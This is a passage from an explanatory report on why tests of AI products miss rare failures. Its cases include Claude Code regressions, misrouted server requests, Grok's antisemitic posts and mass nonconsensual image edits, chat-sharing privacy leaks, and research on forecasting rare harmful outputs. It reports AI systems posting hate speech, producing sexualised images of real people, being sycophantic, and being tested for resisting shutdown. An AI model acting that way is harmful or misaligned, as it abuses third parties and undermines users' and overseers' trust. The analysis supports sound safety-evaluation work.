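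A test that paused a session for an hour and checked one reply would probably have passed, because the first deletion was intended. To catch the bug, a tester had to keep working for several turns after the pause. Anthropic called these idle sessions a corner case, but some customers used them routinely. Willison had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem and estimated he spent more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. He is an unusually heavy user, and Anthropic has not said what share of sessions went idle for an hour. It could have checked that figure before deciding how thoroughly to test them.

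### One line in a system prompt

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length, which helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final replies to 100 words unless the task required more. Staff tested the new prompt for several weeks, saw no decline on the evaluations they had chosen, and released it with the model.

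Anthropic discovered the damage while investigating the earlier complaints, when it removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. The 3% drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a developer runs the old and new prompts on 500 separate tasks each, and both succeed about 70% of the time. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 percentage points. A true drop of 3 points could therefore easily show up as no drop at all, or as a drop of 6 points. With 5,000 tasks each, the standard deviation would be about 0.9 points, making the drop much easier to detect.

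The test set-up adds further uncertainty. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model on the same programming tasks, varying only the computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with unlimited resources than under the strictest limits. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of gaps of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the set-ups match.

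The evidence that the length limit hurt performance is not overwhelming. Anthropic reported a drop on one evaluation from a larger set, and the more evaluations a company runs, the more likely it is that one will fall by chance. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes a fluke less likely, and the limit could plausibly have caused it by leaving the models less room to work through a problem between tool calls.

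The choice of tests may have mattered as much as their precision. In a separate article on evaluating AI agents, Anthropic says that its first evaluations for Claude Code covered narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and that it added evaluations of more complex behaviours later. A limit on response length would naturally do well on a test of concision.

One Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew the line, wrote a script to counteract them, and reported better output. InfoQ treats this report as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression is weak evidence.

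### Why staff did not notice

Many Anthropic employees used a version of Claude Code meant for testing new features, not the exact version customers had. After the April failures, the company promised to have more employees use the public version and to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt. For changes that might reduce intelligence, it also promised to add soak periods, which are fixed waiting times in which slow problems can appear.

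OpenAI had already moved its own staff to the public set-up while investigating complaints about Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report, says that neither staff use nor the main product statistics had shown a decline. The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence had affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Accuracy also fell when Codex repeatedly summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and this was happening in a growing share of sessions. Part of the apparent decline therefore came from changes in how people used the product. Evaluations of two months of prompt changes found no harm.

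The investigation also missed a design decision with severe effects for a small group. On 1 October 2025, OpenAI had released a version of Codex with a new security measure. Before starting another program, Codex erased certain settings that tell programs where to find shared code. Most users were unaffected, but some scientific programs could no longer find their fast mathematical routines and silently switched to slow ones. johnzfitch (2026), in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, traced the problem in January and found that one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. OpenAI then removed the measure from the main program and credited the discovery in its release notes. Codex still gave correct results, so a test that checked only correctness would have passed.

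### How a rate per request becomes a rate per user

Anthropic had investigated an even more confusing set of complaints in the summer of 2025, when three server faults overlapped. On 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for an upcoming feature, conversations of up to a million tokens, and users got worse answers. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the long-conversation servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

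About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, though only 0.8% of requests were misrouted. The share of users affected can be much larger than the share of requests because people send many requests. If each request fails independently with probability *p*, a user who sends *n* requests has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ probability of at least one failure.

| Requests sent | Chance of at least one failure at 0.8% | Chance of at least one failure at 16% |
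| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8% | 16% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 82.5% |
| 45 | 30.3% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 55.2% | over 99.9% |

If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, the chance of at least one of 45 requests going there would be about 30%. A programming assistant can send that many requests in an afternoon. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their next ones were likely to go there too.

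Sticky routing concentrates the failures on fewer people. Suppose 1,000 users send 45 requests each, and 0.8% of the requests, or 360, go wrong. If the failures are independent, they reach about 300 users, most of whom get only one bad answer. If the same 360 failures come in runs of ten, they reach at most 36 users, each of whom gets at least ten bad answers in a row. Reaching 30% of users with sticky routing would therefore have taken more requests or a higher failure rate, and the rate did rise sharply at the end of August.

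The rate of misrouting also depended on where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. A tester who used the model through Google would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

The other two faults began within a day of each other. On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers, and they occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and others got obvious errors in their code. Anthropic withdrew the configuration on 2 September.

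The remaining fault came from an attempted repair. In December 2024, engineers had noticed that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable next word, and had added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, they rewrote the code that chooses words, believed they had fixed the underlying cause, and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug they didn't know about, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

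Anthropic's evaluations did not reveal the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still finish a task and pass the test. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that looked routine. An evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server can't detect that other requests are going to the wrong one. To catch problems like this routing error, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers customers use.

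### Grok and the return of old instructions

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies publicly on the social network X when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the public replies that afternoon, California time. According to the company's apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update made at about 11 pm the night before caused the posts and was live for 16 hours.

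xAI said the update had changed code that ran before the language model received a user's post, and had accidentally added a set of instructions no longer in use. Staff tested the instructions to find the harmful ones and blamed three. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, another to match the tone and context of a post, and a third to reply like a human and be engaging. The last two could pass for ordinary advice on style. In a thread that already contained hate speech, however, they led Grok to join in.

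xAI said that it normally tests Grok's prompt and tools against the kinds of people who use X before releasing a change. It did not say whether this update went through those tests. Engineers may not have considered it a change to Grok's behaviour, since they were editing surrounding code and not the model or the current prompt. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about the limits of testing than the Claude Code cases, in which Anthropic described the checks that each change had passed.

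Some critics doubt that the behaviour was an accident. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points out that xAI had openly changed Grok's system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. The new prompt told Grok to treat subjective views from the media as biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) noted that such claims had to be substantiated. Musk had announced on 4 July that Grok was significantly improved. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.

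The company's explanation also changed. xAI's first statement, which CBS News quoted on 10 July, mentioned improving Grok's training and blocking hate speech, but not old instructions. Musk said Grok had been too compliant and too easy to manipulate. The historian Angus Johnston called these explanations "easily falsified", according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. His reason, according to KnowTechie, was that Grok had sometimes produced hateful content without provocation.

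Johnston's objection is strong against Musk's claim of manipulation but weaker against xAI's later account, since a bot told to be provocative might write something hateful even when nobody in the thread had. The timing also supports xAI's account. The posts that caused the outcry came within hours of the faulty update, while the new public prompt had been in place since the weekend. Still, xAI did not give the results of its experiments with the three lines, so outsiders can't tell how much the new prompt contributed. The update might have done less damage if that prompt had not also encouraged political incorrectness.

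A New York Times analysis gives some support to the critics. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that journalists put 41 political questions to Grok using its past system prompts. They found that instructions such as "be politically incorrect" had moved its answers to the right, and that xAI often changed the public version after complaints from Musk. This is good evidence that xAI deliberately used prompts to alter Grok's politics, but it does not show that anyone wanted the posts about Hitler or that the weekend's change alone would have produced them.

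xAI's record makes carelessness plausible too. In February 2025, an employee had told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter it without review. That safeguard may have been little help in July, when the instructions arrived through other code.

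The general risk was foreseeable. In 2016, users of X, then called Twitter, baited Microsoft's chatbot Tay into praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

### Design decisions and plain bugs

Three of these changes were design decisions that turned out badly. Anthropic chose to lower the reasoning effort and limit the length of replies, and both changes worked as its engineers intended. OpenAI also added its security measure to Codex deliberately, but did not intend its effect on scientific software. The caching error and the three server faults were bugs, although the caching error arose from a reasonable decision to clear old reasoning. The Grok incident had elements of both, because someone at xAI had written the old instructions on purpose but, according to the company, they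 returned by accident.

The harm in the Claude and Codex cases was mostly worse code, wasted hours and usage allowances that ran out early. Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers on 23 April 2026, but nobody has published an estimate of how much work its customers lost. People who watched Claude work could correct it or stop, but those who ran it unattended might have found the errors only after later steps had built on them.

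Grok's posts caused a different kind of harm because they exposed even people who didn't use the chatbot to antisemitic abuse. Their effects also outlasted the faulty instructions. When people asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname a few days later, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) records that xAI responded by adding another line to the system prompt, telling Grok not to rely on outside sources about its identity.

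## What happens when a risky action is put one click away?

A developer can cause harm just by making a model's existing ability easier to use, or its results easier for others to see, even if the model's answer to any given request stays the same. If ten times as many people ask for something harmful and the model complies at the same rate, it produces ten times as much harmful material. The main example again involves Grok. In late December 2025, less than six months after the chatbot's antisemitic posts, X introduced a button for editing pictures with it. Within days, users were publicly using it to undress strangers in photos.

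### An old ability with fewer steps

Grok had been able to do this for months. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X* (Maiberg, 2025), published on the technology site 404 Media on 6 May, reported that people replied to a woman's photo with "remove her clothes" and Grok posted an altered version in the same thread. Grok refused to make anyone entirely nude but would show them in lingerie or a bikini, Newcombe wrote in Gizmodo. Dozens of users seemed to be making such requests. Grok then began to refuse them, according to Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes*. It is unclear why it no longer did so in December.

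*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) lists four steps that making and spreading such a picture used to take: finding a suitable tool, obtaining and uploading a photo, generating the image in private, and posting it somewhere else. On X, one reply to a photo did all of this. As an invented example, suppose half of the people who reach each step give up there. Only 1 in 16 would complete four steps, but half would complete a single step. The number of images would rise eightfold, even though the model is no more capable and the users are no more malicious.

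Seeing the results in public also gave other people the idea of making similar requests. Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) reports that Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw users asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and assumed it would refuse. Nearly naked pictures of her were soon circulating. When she protested on X, copycats asked Grok for more explicit pictures.

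### How many images?

X users got the editing feature on 29 December, according to the news site Newswav. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

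The timing makes it hard to blame the button alone. It had been available for about two days when Musk posted his picture, and those days fall in the quieter period. Users could also type a request to Grok in a reply, as they had in May. The new feature, Musk's promotion of it and the sight of other people's results probably all contributed, and the published counts can't separate their effects.

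The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, was one of two organisations that estimated how many of the images were sexualised. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made over 11 days from 29 December. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the calculation, which gives a total of about 3 million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children, which gives a total of about 23,000. Sampling error could change the larger total by only about 1%, but the figure for children could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

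Conger and her colleagues analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. The journalists used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to identify which were sexual, and they checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

The totals differ mainly because the newspaper counted only women, while the Center also counted men and children. The Center's period was also two days longer. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost 2 million of the Center's 3 million images showed women, or about 43% of all images from that period. A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal attire in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images. Of these, 81% appeared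 to be women, which is also about 43% of all the images. The three analyses therefore give closely matching figures for women.

None of these figures is a count of victims. The Center's definition covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not examine the prompts, so it could not separate altered photos of real people from images Grok had generated from scratch. Some users may also have edited pictures of themselves.

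Based on the newspaper's figures, Grok made about 1.5 million more sexualised images of women in the nine days after Musk's post than in the nine days before. This rough estimate is a minimum, because it counts every image from the earlier period as a sexualised image of a woman.

### What the limits changed

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. On 8 January (some reports give the 9th), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. On 14 January, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the block also applied to subscribers.

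By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok. The Philippines followed but soon lifted its ban after xAI agreed to modify the tool, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). California's attorney general began an investigation, and the European Commission opened another on 26 January. Ofcom's case was still open in October, without findings. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026.

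The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images. After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested the system and found that Grok's public account no longer produced as many. The chatbot still made sexualised images of people without their consent, even when the reporters warned that the subjects were vulnerable. Public use fell once X made it harder, even though the chatbot could still produce the images. This is good evidence that easy access had driven much of the surge, but the outcry may also have put some users off.

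Abuse on the public account continued. Fontana and colleagues examined 50,041 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them, about 3%, a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced it. Nine users accounted for a fifth of these cases. The 3% share can't be compared with the Center's 65%, because the researchers used a much narrower definition and had no data from before the limits.

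Restricting the feature also did not remove the images people had already made. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X.

### Was the feature tested?

No pre-release test of the editing feature has come to light. EU law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services, but Vergnolle found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that X did not mention Grok as a possible risk in any of its three annual reports. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The European Commission is investigating whether X assessed Grok's functions before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers a similar duty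 in British law.

Many critics say the outcome was foreseeable. In an August 2025 letter, AI watchdogs and child safety groups warned xAI that it was one small step from unleashing "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". Dani Pinter of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, told Reuters that what followed was "entirely predictable and avoidable".

X's safety teams had also repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce sexual images of children or celebrities, according to heise online's *Media report*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. xAI's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. These claims come from unnamed employees, but the misuse in May was public, and Grok's later refusals suggest that xAI knew about it.

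xAI answered questions from Reuters and AFP with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". X said it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and TechSpot quotes its warning that people who prompted Grok to make such content would be treated like those who uploaded it. An apology for "lapses in safeguards" also circulated, but The Nation (2026) notes that Grok had generated it, so it says little about what staff believed.

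Users were responsible for their requests, but that does not explain why the product fulfilled them. X introduced restrictions within about two weeks of the launch, so it could probably have had them in place from the start.

Testing would not have caught everything. Fontana's team found that many users asked for small changes, such as a shorter hem or a different pose, which can look innocent without the photo. A test for only nudity or explicit words would have missed many of these. But any tester could have typed "remove her clothes", the request that had made news in May. The Grok case therefore shows neglect more than the limits of testing.

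### Two sharing options

Two privacy cases from the summer of 2025 are less clear-cut. ChatGPT users could already share a conversation through a public link. Earlier that year, OpenAI had quietly added a checkbox to the sharing dialog labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with "Allows it to be shown in web searches" underneath. *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the dialog, in which the box is unticked by default. Ticking it let strangers find a conversation that the user might have meant for one friend.

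At the end of July, Fast Company reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 shared conversations, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Responds to Fresh Privacy Concerns, Removes Feature*. The conversations did not explicitly identify users, but some contained revealing personal details. OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", then announced that Thursday it was withdrawing the option. The option was gone by Friday morning, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*. Some conversations still appeared in Bing and DuckDuckGo for a time.

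This option probably looked harmless before release, since it was off by default and took two deliberate steps to use. But Willison argues that users had to understand how search engines and semi-public links work, and that many people click through dialogs without reading them. OpenAI called the feature a "short-lived experiment" but did not say what it had measured. If it counted ticked boxes, it would have counted people who ticked the box by mistake as interested in the feature.

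A small usability test could have missed the problem too. If 1 in 200 people who shared a chat ticked the box by mistake, a test with 20 people would probably find no mistakes, but a million people sharing chats would make about 5,000. Nobody has established how many of the indexed conversations were shared by accident.

The AI app that Meta launched in April 2025 included a public feed called Discover. Android Authority found that many users seemed to think the Share button saved a conversation privately, despite a small disclaimer and a two-step process. *Incredibly Concerning* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the feed exposed medical details, legal questions and personal confessions. The Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on internet privacy, gathered more than 10,000 signatures on a petition asking Meta to make the design clearer.

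Meta replied that chats were private by default and that users knew when they were sharing them. The contents of the posts suggest that some users did not know, but we can't tell from them how many. By 3 August, the button's description plainly stated that anyone could see a posted conversation, though Willison thought Meta might have updated the wording recently. The feed was still on the app's home page then, about seven weeks after the mid-June press reports.

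Meta has less excuse than OpenAI for missing the problem after release, because anyone who opened the app could see the apparent mistakes. Both companies could have checked for it before release by having people share a conversation and then asking them who could read it, but neither has described such a test.

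## Why can thousands of test prompts miss what billions of conversations reveal?

Tests of a model's answers can miss rare failures for the same reason a small usability test can miss rare mistakes, but the failures developers look for can be thousands of times rarer. Running more tests helps, and researchers have found ways to forecast failures, but neither helps much if the failures arise in a kind of conversation the tests leave out.

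### What a clean test can rule out

The formula that converts Anthropic's rate per request into a rate per user also applies to testing. If a model fails in a random conversation with probability *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of one in a million, this chance is about 1% over 10,000 conversations, 63% over a million and more than 99.9% over 10 million.

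A developer usually doesn't know the failure rate *p* and wants to know how large it might still be after *n* tests without a failure. The standard approach is to find the rate at which all *n* tests would have only a 5% chance of passing, which means solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If *n* tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

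The rule is common in medicine. Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it when considering complications they had not yet seen. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods for monitoring drug safety.

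If a chatbot passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures over a billion conversations. The true number could also be zero, because 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests, is only an upper limit on the failure rate. To lower that limit to 1,000 failures in a billion conversations, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure.

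Even this ceiling holds only if the tests are independent, resemble real conversations and reveal every failure. If the person or program grading the answers misses half the failures, the ceiling doubles to 600,000. If the developer made the 10,000 prompts by slightly varying 100 originals, they may be little more informative than 100 tests, for which the ceiling is 3%. The rule also applies separately to each type of conversation. If only 100 of the 10,000 test conversations were long, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 3% in long conversations.

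### Forecasting from prompts that almost fail

Most tests record only whether an answer was acceptable, not how close the model came to failing. A model might refuse one harmful request every time and another only 99 times in 100, yet a test that makes each request once will probably record two refusals. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this difference using a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model produces a given unwanted behaviour when it answers that prompt once.

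If each prompt has its own elicitation probability, the chance of at least one failure over *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The largest probabilities often account for nearly all of this chance. Suppose users send 100,000 prompts. One has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and each of the others has a one-in-a-billion chance. Together, the other 99,999 prompts add only about 0.01 percentage points to the total. A developer who tests 1,000 of the prompts at random has a 99% chance of leaving out the risky one. But Jones and colleagues also found that many small probabilities could add up to a high overall risk even when no single prompt was especially dangerous.

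Their method uses the worst prompts in a small test to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set:

1. The developer takes a set of test prompts, say 1,000, and estimates the elicitation probability of each. They can do this by collecting many answers to the same prompt, or by calculating how probable the model considers one particular harmful answer.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
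3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. This share is 1 in 1,000 for the top prompt, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on.
4. They fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to rarer prompts, such as the top 1 in 100,000.
5. They convert the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts.

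This can give developers a warning before anything has gone wrong. Suppose, for example, that the top 1 in 100 test prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the top 1 in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, as the prompts become ten times rarer. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent halves again with every further factor of ten, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top 1 in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top 1 in 100,000. The developer has seen no failures, and even the worst test prompt would cause one only once in 10,000 attempts. But they should expect 100,000 real prompts to include one that causes a failure in about 10% of attempts.

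The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assumed the Gumbel family, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially and so becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. They justify this choice partly by analogy with how models improve predictably with more training. Because the analogy is only an intuition, the case for the method rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

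The researchers tested their forecasting method on requests for dangerous information about 19 substances in chemistry and biology. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which concentrates on the ten highest scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

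The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For misuse, this rose to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the danger. Underestimates are worse because they give a developer false reassurance.

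Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who makes one forecast cannot tell which group it belongs to. The errors are partly due to having only ten points, which makes the line depend heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test. Larger tests gave clearly better forecasts.

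The same approach worked for system prompts, which developers and their business customers choose all the time. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would do things like resist being switched off. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on the questions that matter for a forecast, where no system prompt in the test had yet led the model to make the bad choice. There, the average errors were 14 and 18 points. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does in real work.

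The forecasts have two limits that matter for a product as large as ChatGPT. The researchers checked them for sets of prompts up to 1,000 times larger than the test set, but a billion conversations is a million times larger than a test of 1,000 prompts. They expect the trend to continue that far, though nobody has shown that it does. They also assumed that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and did not study what happens when they don't. Real users find new uses for a new model, and people who want to misuse it change their requests when the first ones fail.

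### Measuring rare answers with fewer attempts

Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate the chance that a model gives any harmful answer to a prompt.

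They first showed that testing each request once can miss harmful answers that appear over many attempts. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, 74.0% had produced at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%, so the single-attempt test had also missed a difference in safety between the two models.

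These percentages are less certain than they look because an AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, then after 10,000 attempts at each request, about 63% of the requests will seem to have produced a harmful answer even if none did. Using repeated attempts to find rare failures therefore requires a judge that makes mistakes less often than those failures occur.

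Their estimation method, importance sampling, needs far fewer attempts. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the internal signal that leads it to refuse, and collect answers from that version. They then correct for how much less likely the original model is to write those answers. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original is 250/500 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Asking the original model 500 times would have had only about a 5% chance of producing even one harmful answer.

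In the researchers' tests, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer attempts than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. It also worked for sycophancy, which they measured on 20 leading questions. It helped most when the unwanted behaviour was rarest.

The estimates that took less compute showed how strongly the risk depends on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. For one request about demeaning people, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 7 million with the original wording and about 1 in 700 with the worst rewording. A developer who tested only the original wording, however precisely, would have underestimated the risk from a user who typed the worst rewording by a factor of about 10,000.

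The researchers then used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecast fitted well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so both groups almost certainly contained versions of the same requests, and the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. The result supports the method for combining estimates, but it doesn't support extrapolating from thousands of prompts to billions.

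The method also needs access to the model's internal workings, which developers have but outside testers of commercial models usually lack. So far, the researchers have tried it only on single questions, with models that do not reason before answering.

### Conversations unlike the tests

Running more tests doesn't help if they leave out the kind of conversation in which failures happen. Suppose 1% of conversations run to hundreds of messages, and a model fails in 1 in 1,000 of these but never in a short one. A billion conversations would contain 10,000 failures. A developer who tested the model only with single questions could run a billion tests and find none of these failures.

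OpenAI described a weakness of this sort in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025). The company said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that the safeguards were meant to prevent. OpenAI did not say how often this happened or how long a conversation had to be before it did.

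A long conversation gives a model more chances to fail even if its safeguards never weaken. OpenAI's admission was more serious because it meant that later replies could be more likely to fail than earlier ones. To detect this, testers have to compare late replies with early ones, which they cannot do with a set of single questions.

The right answer can also depend on what the user said earlier. A question that looks ordinary by itself may call for caution if the user has previously shown signs of distress or an intention to hurt someone. If a test presents only the final question, a helpful answer is correct and passes. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes training ChatGPT to take such warning signs into account. The signs may also be in a different conversation, so a separate model writes short "safety summaries" that ChatGPT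 can consult later. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% and 52% respectively. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the summaries.

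These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI gave no starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In October 2025, the company had reported that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the May 2026 tests must have been harder or have measured something else. The figures do show that more than a year after GPT-4o's sycophantic update, OpenAI's models still had considerable room to improve in conversations where danger emerged gradually.

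Tests for some kinds of conversation did not exist until after a launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced one test for users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and another for unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had released in August, before the tests were available, avoided forbidden content in 27.3% of the mental health cases and 50.7% of the emotional reliance cases. It had scored 87.4% on an older test of conversations about self-harm. An updated version released on 3 October scored 92.6% and 97.6% on the two new tests.

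OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores were almost guaranteed to be low. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the August and October versions on both difficult test conversations and recent real traffic, which shows how far results on hard tests differ from results in use. The first column of figures below is calculated from OpenAI's published test scores.

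| Subject | Fall in unwanted answers on the hard test | Estimated fall in real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis and mania | 89% (from 73% to 8% of answers) | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | about 80% |

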